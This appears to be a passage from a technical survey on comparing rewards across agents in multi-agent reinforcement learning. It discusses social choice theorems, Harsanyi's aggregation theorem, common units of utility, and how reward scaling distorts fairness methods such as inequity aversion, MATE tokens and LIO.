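If the agents' returns have a common unit but separate offsets, ranking options by the sum of returns is the only ordering that satisfies the Pareto condition and anonymity. Anonymity means that swapping the returns of two agents leaves an option exactly as good as before. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this with an argument from the mathematician John Milnor. For example, (9, 1) and (4, 6) have the same total. By anonymity, we can sort each list from lowest to highest, which gives (1, 9) and (4, 6). By invariance, we can subtract the same number from an agent's return in both lists.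 Subtracting 1 from the first return and 6 from the second leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0), which are the same list after sorting, so the original lists tie. Repeating these steps shows that any two lists with equal totals tie. If the totals differ, the Pareto condition implies that the list with the higher total is better. For example, X's total is 1 higher than Y's, so lowering both agents' returns from X by 0.5 gives (9.5, −0.5), which ties with Y. X is better than (9.5, −0.5) for both agents, so X is better than Y.

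Without anonymity, the result is a weighted sum, and the theorem does not determine the weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, but this is only reasonable if someone has already matched the agents' units. The theorem applies both to B's original returns and to the same returns multiplied by ten, but the equal-weight sum is highest for X in one case and for Z in the other.

Nebel also objects that anonymity makes no sense if only differences are comparable, because giving B the same level of welfare as A then has no meaning. One can swap the agents' gains and losses instead. But if such swaps never affect the ranking, and an outcome ranks higher whenever someone gains and nobody loses, then outcomes must be ranked by the sum of welfare, even without an invariance condition. The assumption about swaps is so close to this conclusion that the theorem gives little independent support for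 adding.

If levels are comparable but differences are not, the size of a gain cannot matter, and the ranking has to depend on who is better off than whom. The main theorem here concerns leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off agent, then the third, and so on. Maximin ranks X and Z equally because both have a lowest return of 0, whereas leximin prefers X because its other return is 10 instead of 4. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that with three or more agents, leximin is the only ordering that is invariant to common increasing transformations and meets four further conditions:

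- Strict Pareto: an option is better if some agent gains and none loses. Maximin fails this, since it ranks (10, 0) and (20, 0) equally.
- Separability: agents who get the same return from both options have no influence on how the two compare.
- Minimal individual symmetry: for any two agents, there is some case in which a gain to one exactly offsets a loss to the other.
- Minimal equity: in at least one conflict between two agents, the option that is better for the worse-off agent is at least as good.

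The last condition rules out leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off agent. When only levels can be compared, these conditions allow no compromise between the two extremes.

For positive returns with a fixed zero and separate scale factors, the welfare function is a product. The proof uses logarithms, which turn multiplication by aᵢ into addition of ln aᵢ. An ordering of returns that is invariant to separate scale factors therefore becomes an ordering of logarithms that is invariant to separate offsets. If the ordering is also continuous and satisfies strict Pareto, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the logarithms, which is equivalent to ranking them by a product of powers of the returns. Anonymity makes the powers equal, which gives Nash welfare with a baseline of zero. The theorem does not cover X or Z, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. It also does not cover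 negative returns, which can occur in Harvest.

### Three ways to avoid a dictator

Suppose a designer wants a rule that gives a complete ranking for every profile, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. If scales and offsets are arbitrary, there are three ways to get one.

Using the sum requires comparing A's gains with B's, and using maximin requires comparing their welfare levels. The agents' separate preferences provide neither comparison, so the designer must get it from another source, such as a shared resource or an ethical judgment.

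A second possibility is to fix a zero point, or some other reference level, for each agent. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that even the class of separate scale factors, which seems to involve no comparisons, preserves every agent's zero. Nebel gives an example of a rule that needs only each agent's own ranking and a threshold for each agent. The rule prefers the option that puts more agents above their thresholds and breaks ties by following a fixed order of agents. With thresholds of 5 for A and 2 for B, Y satisfies both agents while X and Z satisfy one each, so Y wins. Multiplying B's returns by 10 raises B's threshold to 20, and Y still wins. The rule does not compare how well off A and B are, but its result depends heavily on the thresholds. If B's threshold were 3.5 in the original units, each policy would satisfy one agent and the fixed order would determine the winner.

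The remaining way is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that the ranking of two policies can depend on which others are feasible. A rule can then use the fact that Y lies three-quarters of the way from B's worst policy to its best and six-tenths of the way from A's worst to its best. These fractions stay the same whatever the scales and offsets. Relative utilitarianism uses them by rescaling each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1 and adding them. Its weakness, as Arrow pointed out, is that adding an option every agent considers the worst can change which option comes first.

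### Whether the theorems apply to a single environment

Arrow's and Sen's theorems are about rules that must rank options for every possible profile, but a designer may have only one environment with one reward function for each agent. Independence doesn't restrict the ranking within a single profile, because it compares the rankings of different profiles. Morreau and Weymark (2016) explain in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that Pareto indifference still guarantees an ordering of the lists of returns that occur in the profile, but the ordering can be different for every profile. A designer could therefore use the sum in one environment and leximin in the next. A designer who has only X, Y and Z to rank, with the returns as given, can put Y first without violating any of Arrow's conditions.

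However, one environment still has many profiles. B's returns of (0, 3, 4) and (0, 30, 40) describe the same preferences in the same environment, and invariance requires the same ranking for both. D'Aspremont and Gevers discuss versions of the theory in which the agents' preferences are fixed and only the numbers that represent them vary. So a designer with a single environment can ignore independence, but must still decide whether rescaling an agent's rewards should change the group's choice.

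Independence can also be unnecessary if the set of options is rich enough. Nebel notes that within a single profile, Pareto indifference alone ensures that one ordering covers all conceivable lists of returns, provided that every such list belongs to some option. Three policies fall far short of this condition. If the agents can draw X, Y or Z at random before each episode, their expected returns can be any point in the triangle with corners (10, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 4). There are then infinitely many options, but they still cover only a small part of the plane.

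How much the theorems matter depends on how the designer will use the rule. In one environment with a fixed list of policies, giving up independence does little harm, since no new policy can be added that would reverse the ranking of two others. But someone who writes a benchmark for many games has to choose a rule before seeing the returns, which is close to the situation the theorems describe. The same is true of training, where the learners keep finding new policies.

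### Real changes in welfare and changes of units

Sen raised an early form of another objection, to the invariance condition itself, in 1977. If everyone's utility doubles, either everyone is better off or someone has halved the unit of measurement. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the invariance condition treats them alike. In a game about apples, a doubling of all returns might mean that every agent ate twice as many apples or that the designer now gives a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. One could reasonably want a welfare function to respond only to the first change.

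Morreau and Weymark construct an example in which the difference matters. Two people have utilities of (40, 70) under option x and (50, 50) under option y, and the minimum acceptable level is 25. If both people reach the minimum under both options, the rule compares sums. Otherwise, it compares the lowest utilities. At first x wins, by 110 to 100. Everyone's actual welfare then halves, to (20, 35) under x and (25, 25) under y. The first person is now below the minimum under x, so the rule compares the lowest utilities and y wins, by 25 to 20. Finally, halving the unit of measurement returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50) but raises the minimum to 50, so y should still win. A functional that receives only the utility numbers must rank x above y again, because those numbers are the same as at the start.

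Morreau and Weymark solve this by giving the functional the measurement scale as well as the numbers. The ranking must then stay the same when the numbers and the scale change together, but it can change when welfare changes on a fixed scale. This much weaker requirement allows any ordering on one chosen scale, including the one in their example, and determines only how to translate that ordering to other scales.

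The standard condition is restrictive even when both levels and differences are comparable. Roberts considers a rule that ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Halving all utilities and adding 5 turns the second list into (9, 12), while doubling the original utilities and subtracting 10 turns it into (6, 18). Both transformations leave the first list unchanged, so the rule must rank all four lists equally. It therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

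Nebel ranks distributions of welfare itself, without numbers. Making the gaps between B's levels of welfare ten times larger is then a real change, and it is unclear why the group's ranking should never respond to it. Nebel concludes that the absence of comparisons between people does not by itself imply Sen's extension. One of his counterexamples takes a fixed gap in each person's welfare as that person's yardstick and adds up everyone's gains and losses, measured in their own yardsticks. Suppose A's yardstick is 2 units of return and B's is 1. A loses two yardsticks and B gains three in moving from X to Y, while A loses three and B gains one in moving from Y to Z, so Y is best. Multiplying B's rewards by 10 also lengthens B's yardstick to 10 units, so the ranking stays the same.

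A defender of invariance can reply that we could never find out which yardsticks are correct. Nebel discusses a similar argument that if we cannot distinguish two possible distributions of welfare, we cannot know a ranking that depends on the difference between them. He answers that the correct ranking may well be partly unknowable, and that our judgments about which outcomes are better can be evidence about people's welfare. But he accepts that a theory without special levels or gaps is simpler and, other things being equal, preferable.

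This defense of yardsticks works better for judging which outcomes are really better than for designing a welfare function. A designer cannot leave the yardsticks unknown, because the program needs numbers. The objection also doesn't support adding raw returns, because Morreau and Weymark agree with Sen that a pure change of scale, such as multiplying B's rewards by 10 while everything else stays the same, should not affect the ranking. Yardsticks prevent the reversal because the designer adjusts them whenever the units change, but they also act as weights. With yardsticks of 2 and 1, the rule counts each unit of B's original returns twice as much as one of A's. Neither agent's reward function gives a reason to prefer that ratio to another.

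## Common units for comparing different agents' returns

Counting one unit of B's return as equal to one, two or ten units of A's requires a justification from outside their reward functions. This could be a fact about A and B, such as how much satisfaction each one gets, or a convention that people have good reasons to adopt. Economists have long disagreed about whether such facts exist even for humans, whose minds are much more alike than two arbitrary reward functions.

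### Robbins's objection and the replies to it

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could support a comparison between two people's satisfaction. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistributing income, which held that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction because an extra pound is worth less to people the more money they have. Robbins accepted the premise as a statement about one person's choices, but the conclusion also compares a rich person's satisfaction with a poor person's. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch A choose. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B each know only their own experience, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction.

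Robbins imagined someone who believes that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction as other people from the same income. We might find this hateful, he wrote, but we could not prove it false. Robbins still accepted comparisons between people. He thought that treating everyone as equally capable of satisfaction was a convention that convenience or ethics could justify, but science could not. In a comment on the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he described the practical implications of his disagreement with Harrod as very slender.

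John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, replied in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) that comparisons can be mistaken without being meaningless. Someone with a spare concert ticket may wonder which friend would enjoy it most. If the same psychological laws determine how everyone's satisfaction depends on their circumstances and personal characteristics, such as genes, education and experience, then this question has a correct answer, even if we know little about the laws and often guess wrong. Harsanyi admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

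*Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) gives an example in which ignoring comparisons between people would be absurd. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y, and the fifth prefers y. We then learn that the four would get to choose 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has an illness that will kill her under x and that doctors will treat under y. Nobody's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now choose y. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* proposes a unit for happiness, the smallest increase a person can notice, taken from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth.

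Robbins's objection is stronger for artificial agents than for people, because these replies rely on people having experiences and resembling each other. We may know all of a program's code, the equivalent of all the personal characteristics, without knowing of any law that connects it to satisfaction. The smallest difference in return that a program can register depends on how many digits the computer stores. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, accept that artificial agents may have no welfare in the ordinary sense, or none that we can find out about.

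### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

One way to try to avoid the problem is to start from principles about what a reasonable group ranking looks like, as *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* does (Harsanyi, 1955). Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that the individuals' rankings of lotteries and the group's ranking all meet the conditions for maximizing expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto condition: if everyone finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group, and if one lottery is better for someone and worse for no one, the group ranks it higher. Under these assumptions, the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

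*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people who receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each assigns a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. On the group's scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. The problem is to find the group's score when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

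Two lotteries are each decided by a coin toss. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so the lotteries are equally good by the Pareto condition. Their expected scores must therefore be equal, so the score for giving the apple and strawberry together is the sum of the scores for giving each one alone.

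Now suppose that Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise). If Bob gets a coconut in any case, the group must share her indifference. Ann's apple then adds 0.7 times whatever the group's score is when she alone gets a banana. If that score is w, and the corresponding score for Bob is v, the total is

w × Ann's utility + v × Bob's utility

The weight w is how good it is for the group if only Ann gets a banana, and v is how good it is if only Bob gets one. They add up to 1 because the score is 1 when both get a banana, but the theorem's assumptions allow weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as well as 0.9 and 0.1.

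For X, Y and Z, the theorem implies that the group's score is A's return plus k times B's, for some positive k. A coin toss between X and Z gives A an expected return of 5 and B 2. Both agents prefer Y to this toss, so Y cannot rank below both X and Z. The theorem also excludes maximin and Nash welfare applied to expected returns. Both give X and Z a score of 0, but maximin gives the coin toss 2 and Nash welfare gives it 10. A group that maximizes expected utility must consider a toss between two equally good options as good as either one. Some critics reject this requirement because the toss gives both agents a chance. People who accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions can still rank any of the three policies first, because k can be any positive number.

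Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that both weights disappear from the formula if the units of Ann's and Bob's utilities are chosen suitably. The claim that welfare is the sum of utilities therefore has little content until someone fixes the units. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that the weights are dimensional constants, like the constants in physics that have units. If B's weight is 2 per unit of return and the designer multiplies B's rewards by 10, the weight becomes 0.2 per new unit, and the ranking stays the same. On this view, the theorem doesn't require comparing Ann's well-being with Bob's. Adjusting the weight this way prevents accidental reversals, as the yardsticks in Nebel's counterexample did, but someone still has to choose the original weight of 2.

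### A commodity that everyone values equally

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seemed to be no "outside thing" against which to measure two people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) describes what such a thing would look like. In the simplest case, each person's utility is the amount they have of some good plus a term that depends only on other goods. Giving anyone t more units of that good raises their utility by t, so the good can serve as a common unit.

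A virtual commodity generalizes this idea. It is a family of transfers φₜ, one for each amount t, that turn one state of the world into another. Adding zero units leaves the state unchanged, so φ₀(x) = x, and adding t units and then s more has the same effect as adding t + s at once. A transfer could, for instance, shift probabilities in a lottery rather than move a physical good. Some transfers may be too large to be feasible.

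A virtual commodity can measure an agent's preferences if more of it is always better for the agent and if adding the same amount to two options never reverses their order. Caradonna and Raines prove that there is then a utility function u for which

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

and that it is unique up to an added constant. To find the gap between x and y, one asks how much of the commodity would make x as good as y for the agent. If the answer is 3 units, the gap is 3. Conversely, every utility function in their theory, which covers smooth preferences, has at least one such unit.

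Caradonna and Raines define the utilities of several agents as comparable if a single virtual commodity satisfies the equation for all of them. Such a commodity does not always exist. For example, if no alternative to some state would be better for everyone, no commodity can be good for all the agents in that state. When a common unit does exist, Caradonna and Raines say only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as amounts of the same thing, not that the unit measures what anyone feels.

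Their next theorem concerns a planner who ranks options using comparable utilities. If the planner meets Arrow's independence condition, a strong Pareto condition and anonymity, and uses only comparisons of utility differences, then the planner must rank options by the sum of utilities. The proof closely follows d'Aspremont and Gevers's for unit-comparable returns. The new part is the definition of the common unit, which the older theorem assumed.

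### Choosing the commodity chooses the welfare function

When agents maximize expected returns, the states are lotteries over joint policies, and a virtual commodity is a way of shifting probability. A translation is a virtual commodity that always makes the same change. Suppose each unit moves probability to Y, taking it equally from X and Z. Moving 0.1 of probability this way raises A's expected return by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and B's by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Both agents gain the same amount, so their original returns already have a common unit, and X has the largest sum of returns.

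However, the probability could come from X and Z in other proportions. The table shows three cases. Gains are per unit of probability moved, and each agent's comparable utility is its return divided by its gain.

| Share taken from X | A's gain | B's gain | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Sum for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | **8** | 6.7 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 17 | **20** |

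All three units meet the definition, but each leads to a different choice of policy. The less an agent gains from the transfer, the more each unit of its return counts, because the equation gives the transfer equal value for every agent. Multiplying B's rewards by 10 would also multiply B's gain by 10, leaving every sum in the table unchanged. A fixed commodity therefore prevents the accidental reversal, but someone has to choose the commodity. Caradonna and Raines point out that Harsanyi's theorem left this choice open, since each direction of translation gives one set of weights.

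They derive two other welfare functions in the same way, using lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. A and B don't agree on the best and worst of X, Y and Z, so we add two imaginary outcomes purely for measurement. Low gives both agents 0, and High gives A 10 and B 4. A translation that moves probability from Low to High raises A's return by 10 and B's by 4 per unit of probability. Dividing each agent's returns by that agent's gain makes them run from 0 to 1 for both agents, and the sums for X, Y and Z are then 1, 1.35 and 1. This method, called relative utilitarianism, ranks Y first.

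Nash welfare comes from a dilation about the worst outcome, Low. Adding t units multiplies the probability of every other outcome by eᵗ and takes the extra probability from Low. With t = ln 2, a lottery with a 60% chance of Low and a 40% chance of Y becomes one with a 20% chance of Low and an 80% chance of Y. The expected returns double, from 2.4 to 4.8 for A and from 1.2 to 2.4 for B. In general, adding t units multiplies each agent's expected return, measured from the worst outcome, by eᵗ, which adds t to its logarithm. These logarithms are therefore the comparable utilities, and adding them gives Nash welfare.

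Caradonna and Raines prove that for a sufficiently diverse group of agents that maximize expected utility, every common unit is a translation, a dilation or a mixture of the two. This partly answers the complaint that Harsanyi had no good reason to add expected utilities instead of, say, their squares. But the result requires enough agents with different preferences, at least three when there are three outcomes. With only A and B, their test for comparability excludes almost nothing. Two utilities pass whenever the shifts in probability that raise them fastest point in neither the same nor opposite directions, so A's return and the square of B's return would also pass.

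Caradonna and Raines say that when several common units exist, the planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose among them. Robbins could accept all their theorems and still object. Moving probability from X and Z to Y does help both agents, but the claim that it helps them equally is an interpretation. The other two rows of the table rest on incompatible interpretations of the same kind.

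### Units that the designer chooses

In the version of Clean Up where two of the five agents receive a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1, the group's total could count those agents' apples once or twice. The easiest way to choose is to follow the designer's intent. If the designer set the reward to 2 because those apples matter twice as much, the total should count them twice.

The size of a number in a reward function is poor evidence of how much anything matters. Designers often pick a scale because it helps the agent learn. If each agent has a different owner, every owner also has an incentive to write larger numbers. B's owner could change the group's choice from X to Z by multiplying B's rewards by 10.

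The best reply is to ask the designer to compare outcomes instead of units. If the designer's judgments about the group meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, they already imply weights, and one comparison can reveal them. If the designer considers X and Z equally good, then 10 = 4k, so k = 2.5, and Y ranks first with a score of 13.5. This judgment is about what happens to A and B, so it doesn't change when someone rescales B's rewards. Robbins would not have objected to a convention adopted openly and defended on ethical or practical grounds.

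This is convincing when one designer is responsible for the whole group, such as a company that runs all the robots in its warehouse. The agents' rewards are then tools for achieving the company's aims, and the weights only have to reflect those aims. It is much less convincing when the agents belong to different people, none of whom has the authority to set the others' weights.

### Units of a shared resource

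We could instead count apples. We would then divide the returns of the two agents with larger rewards by 2 before adding them to the total, which would again be the number of apples eaten. In Caradonna and Raines's terms, the commodity is an extra apple for every agent. Where rewards count money, it would be an extra dollar.

But equal amounts of a resource can differ in value. Two agents might gather apples for a hospital that is short of food while the other three fill a warehouse. Equal amounts of money can differ in value too, as Caradonna and Raines show with three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue. They measure each household's welfare as the amount of money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. The total loss is then 1.55 from a tax on the first good and 1.31 from a tax on the second. They also measure welfare in a unit that all three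 households share, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. The total losses are then 0.65 and 0.88, so the second tax now does more harm. One household has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80% of it on the first good, and the money measure gives its losses extra weight. The households' money measures also have no common unit, even though they use the same reference prices.

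When agents discount differently, the timing of the common unit also affects how much weight each agent's returns get. An immediate apple adds equally to the returns of agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, but a permanent supply of apples adds ten times as much to the second agent's returns. Relative to the first agent's returns, the second agent's therefore get a tenth as much weight if the unit is a permanent supply as they do if it is an immediate apple.

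One defense of resource units is that they measure output, which is often what the designer cares about. A stronger argument for maximizing the total applies when the agents can also pay each other, and it doesn't assume that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose policy X earns A $10 and B nothing, while policy Y earns them $6 and $3. If the agents adopt X and A pays B $3.50, they end up with $6.50 and $3.50, so both are better off than under Y. Whenever one policy produces more total money than another, some set of payments makes everyone better off under the first.

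However, this argument holds only if someone actually makes the payments. Otherwise, B gets nothing under X, even though A could have compensated B. Sourbut and colleagues mention exchange rates between goods as one possible source of trade-offs between agents, but add that such rates may or may not be fair.

### Units taken from the people whom agents serve

Many agents act on someone's behalf. In what Sourbut and colleagues call a delegation game, each of several people, the principals, leaves all decisions to their own artificial agent. The agents' utilities determine how they behave, but the principals' welfare, defined as the average of the principals' utilities, is what ultimately matters. The two apple-gathering agents would then deserve double weight only if their apples did twice as much for the people they serve.

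The paper separates two ways in which an agent's utility can differ from its principal's. An agent is perfectly aligned if it ranks all lotteries over outcomes exactly as its principal does. But its utility can still have a different scale. To measure the scale, one subtracts a midpoint or average from the utility function and calculates the size of what remains. The ratio

rᵢ = size of principal i's utility / size of agent i's utility

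shows how much a unit of the agent's utility is worth in units of its principal's. In one example, two self-driving cars choose routes for their passengers. Both cars' utilities run from 0 to 6, while one passenger's runs from 2 to 4 and the other's from 0 to 6. The paper takes half the range as the size, which makes the ratios 1/3 and 1. An equal-weight sum of the cars' utilities therefore gives the first passenger three times as much weight as the sum of the passengers' utilities would.

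If the agents are capable enough to maximize their own total welfare and each is perfectly aligned, the result is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one of them without being worse for another. But it is certain to maximize the principals' total welfare only if all the ratios are equal. Suppose that A's principal gets exactly A's return from each policy and B's principal gets ten times B's. The agents choose X, which has the largest sum of their own returns, and the principals get a total of 10 instead of the 40 that Z would have given them. Both agents are aligned and capable, so the whole loss comes from the unequal ratios of 1 and 10. Sourbut and colleagues derive a general upper bound on the principals' loss, with separate terms for misalignment, limited capability and unequal ratios. The last term is zero if the ratios are equal or if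 the agents all want the same thing. In their simulations of 100,000 games, principals could lose from unequal ratios even when the agents were perfectly aligned and achieved the highest possible total for themselves.

The natural remedy, rescaling each agent's utility until every ratio is 1, only makes A's units match those of A's principal and B's match those of B's principal. It remains unclear whether the two principals' units are comparable, which Robbins doubted. The sizes also depend on technical choices, such as how much weight each possible outcome gets. And if the sizes come from what people report, anyone can gain influence by exaggerating. In a variant of Pearce's example, the fifth child has no illness but predicts that x would cause her a deep personal crisis. If a planner gave such predictions a lot of weight, people would soon make more of them.

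Still, this shifts the comparison to people, where it makes more sense. We have some idea of what it would mean for one passenger to suffer more than another from a delay, and we can estimate it using observation, shared human psychology and the ordinary judgments that Harsanyi described. There may be no comparable fact about two reward functions. If the evidence is weak, equal treatment by convention is also easier to defend for people than for programs, since an owner can run any number of copies of a program. But the approach needs an identifiable person behind each agent. Sourbut and colleagues assume exactly one principal per agent and leave other arrangements, such as an assistant that serves a whole household, to future work.

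## Learning methods that compare or transfer rewards between agents

Many methods for training groups of agents compare rewards between agents, even though no principal, shared resource or designer's judgment justifies a common unit. Some penalize the difference between two agents' rewards. Others let agents transfer reward to each other, and the recipient gets the same amount that the sender gives. Both kinds of method assume that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent. This assumption is harmless when all agents earn the same reward for the same thing, such as 1 for an apple, which may be why few of the papers discuss it.

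### Inequity aversion

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human fairness from behavioral economics. Each of n agents learns from its own reward minus two penalties:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other agents. The α term penalizes an agent for being behind and the β term for being ahead. Because agents rarely earn rewards at the same step, the penalties compare running totals that give older rewards gradually less weight.

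The method worked best with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In Clean Up, groups of five agents averse to being ahead found solutions in which two of them cleaned. In Harvest, one agent averse to being behind was enough to stop the others from depleting the apples, because it learned to fine them. Each fine reduced the target's reward by 50 and the sender's by 1, so the group lost much of its reward to fines.

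A prisoner's dilemma shows how the penalties depend on units. Let the rewards be minus the years each agent spends in prison:

- T = 0, the temptation payoff, for defecting against a cooperator
- R = −1, for mutual cooperation
- P = −2, for mutual defection
- S = −3, the sucker payoff, for cooperating against a defector

With inequity aversion, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 − 3β, while mutual cooperation gives each agent −1. Cooperating is therefore better only if β is above 1/3. At β = 0.5, defecting gives −1.5, so neither agent gains by abandoning mutual cooperation.

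*Fairness over Equality* changes this game by giving one prisoner an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. The extra years don't affect what that prisoner prefers, but they leave it worse off than the other in every outcome, so the β penalty never applies to it. If the other prisoner cooperates and α = 5, cooperating gives it −6 − 5 × 5 = −31, while defecting gives −5 − 5 × 2 = −15. A constant that should make no difference has turned the fairness penalty into a reason to defect, because defecting lengthens the other prisoner's sentence and narrows the gap between them.

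Similar behavior appeared in the paper's version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the others took the apples. The paper also includes tests of social value orientation, which penalizes an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target. With this method, the low-reward agents used their beams to knock high-reward agents out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which narrowed the gap in rewards. Social value orientation depends even more on units because its penalty is a fixed weight times an angle. Multiplying everyone's rewards by 10 leaves the penalty unchanged, so it counts a tenth as much relative to the rewards.

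As with the group's total, the right response depends on why the rewards differ. If an apple really does three times as much good for one agent as for another, a fairness penalty should respond to the gap, but without encouraging sabotage. If the rewards differ only because of how the designers wrote the reward functions, the agents are punishing each other over a gap that doesn't reflect any real difference in benefit.

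### The Gini equality score

Hughes and colleagues also scored their groups with an equality index based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For returns R₁ to Rₙ,

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n × ΣRᵢ)

and the equality score is 1 minus this. For policy Y, with returns of 6 and 3, the double sum counts the gap of 3 twice, so the coefficient is 6/(4 × 9) = 0.167. Doubling B's rewards makes the returns 6 and 6 and the coefficient 0. If 10 is added to both returns instead, the gap is still 3 but the coefficient falls to 6/(4 × 29) = 0.052. Only a common scale factor leaves it unchanged.

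Adding 10 to both returns leaves the inequity penalties unchanged, because they depend on the gap between the returns, not on its share of the total. Adding the same constant to every return can therefore raise a group's equality score without changing its members' inequity penalties.

Negative returns cause a worse problem. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) used this score in a version of Harvest that subtracts 2.5 from every agent's return per episode. If two agents pick five apples and one apple, their equality score is 0.67 without the penalty. With it, their returns are 2.5 and −1.5, the coefficient is 8/(4 × 1) = 2, and the score is −1, outside the intended range of 0 to 1. The distortion shrinks as harvests grow. For 50 apples and 10, the penalty only lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.64.

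### Fixed tokens

Phan and colleagues propose Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), a way for agents to reward each other. After each step, an agent checks whether its reward and prospects are at least as good as it had estimated. If so, it acknowledges its neighbors by sending each a token, a reward of fixed size x. If a neighbor's own reward plus the token leaves it at least as well off as it had estimated, it sends back x. Otherwise, it sends back −x. Each agent learns from the sum of its own reward, the largest token it received, and the lowest reply.

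Altmann and colleagues work out how this changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent R + 2x, since both receive a token and a favorable reply. If one agent defects, it gets T − x and the other gets S + x. Mutual defection still gives each agent P. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent does, if x is at least (T − R)/3 and at least P − S. With the payoffs above, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1, so the default token of 1 is just enough. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, the token must be at least 10. With a token of 1, an agent facing a defector would then get −29 for cooperating and −20 for defecting.

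Tokens can also be too large. The calculation assumes that the victim rejects the defector's token, but the victim would accept a large enough one. Phan and colleagues observed this in the Coin game, where collecting any coin earns 1 but taking a coin of another agent's color reduces that agent's reward by 2. With four agents, only a token of 1 gave the highest level of cooperation. With larger tokens, one agent often used them to get the others to move away and collected the coins itself. In Harvest, tokens from 0.5 to 2 worked well, but above 2 most agents stopped picking apples because they earned more by sending each other tokens while doing nothing.

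Unlike most work in this area, the paper states the assumption about units. Its limitations section says that all agents "share the same currency", and that agents with different currencies would need their own token values and a way to convert between them.

In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) tested unequal tokens in the two-agent Coin game. Cooperation was highest when both agents used a token of 1 or both used 2. It was lower when one used 1 and the other 2, and it fell further as the gap grew. Equal tokens should cause a similar problem if the agents' rewards are on different scales, since a token of 1 counts for a tenth as much to an agent whose rewards have been multiplied by 10.

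The paper also reports that a token of 1 fails when all the rewards in the Coin game are scaled down. In its solution, each agent adjusts its token using its own estimates of future reward, and the agents then agree on a common value. This helps when the agents' rewards are all large or all small. But it assumes "overall similar value functions", and no common value suits both agents if the right token is 1 for one and 10 for the other.

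### Learned incentives

A more flexible approach is to let agents learn how much reward to give each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduce Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which gives each agent a second neural network. This network takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them, between zero and a cap. The recipients update their policies using their own rewards plus those they receive from other agents. The giving agent then observes how the recipients behave after the update and adjusts the rewards it gives to increase its own return minus a penalty proportional to the total it gives.

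In a two-agent Escape Room, where one agent loses 1 by pulling the lever so that the other can earn 10, pairs of LIO agents came close to the highest possible total reward of 9. In Clean Up, one LIO agent specialized in cleaning, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

Yang and colleagues chose the form of the cost of giving incentives so that it has the same physical "units" as the rewards. These are the giver's units, but the recipient adds the same number to rewards in its own units. The incentive needed for the same work therefore depends on the scale of the recipient's rewards. In Escape Room, an incentive slightly above 1 makes pulling the lever worthwhile, and the cap is 2. If the lever puller's rewards were ten times larger, it would lose 10 by pulling, and no permitted incentive could make up for that. If they were ten times smaller, an incentive just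 above 0.1 would be enough.

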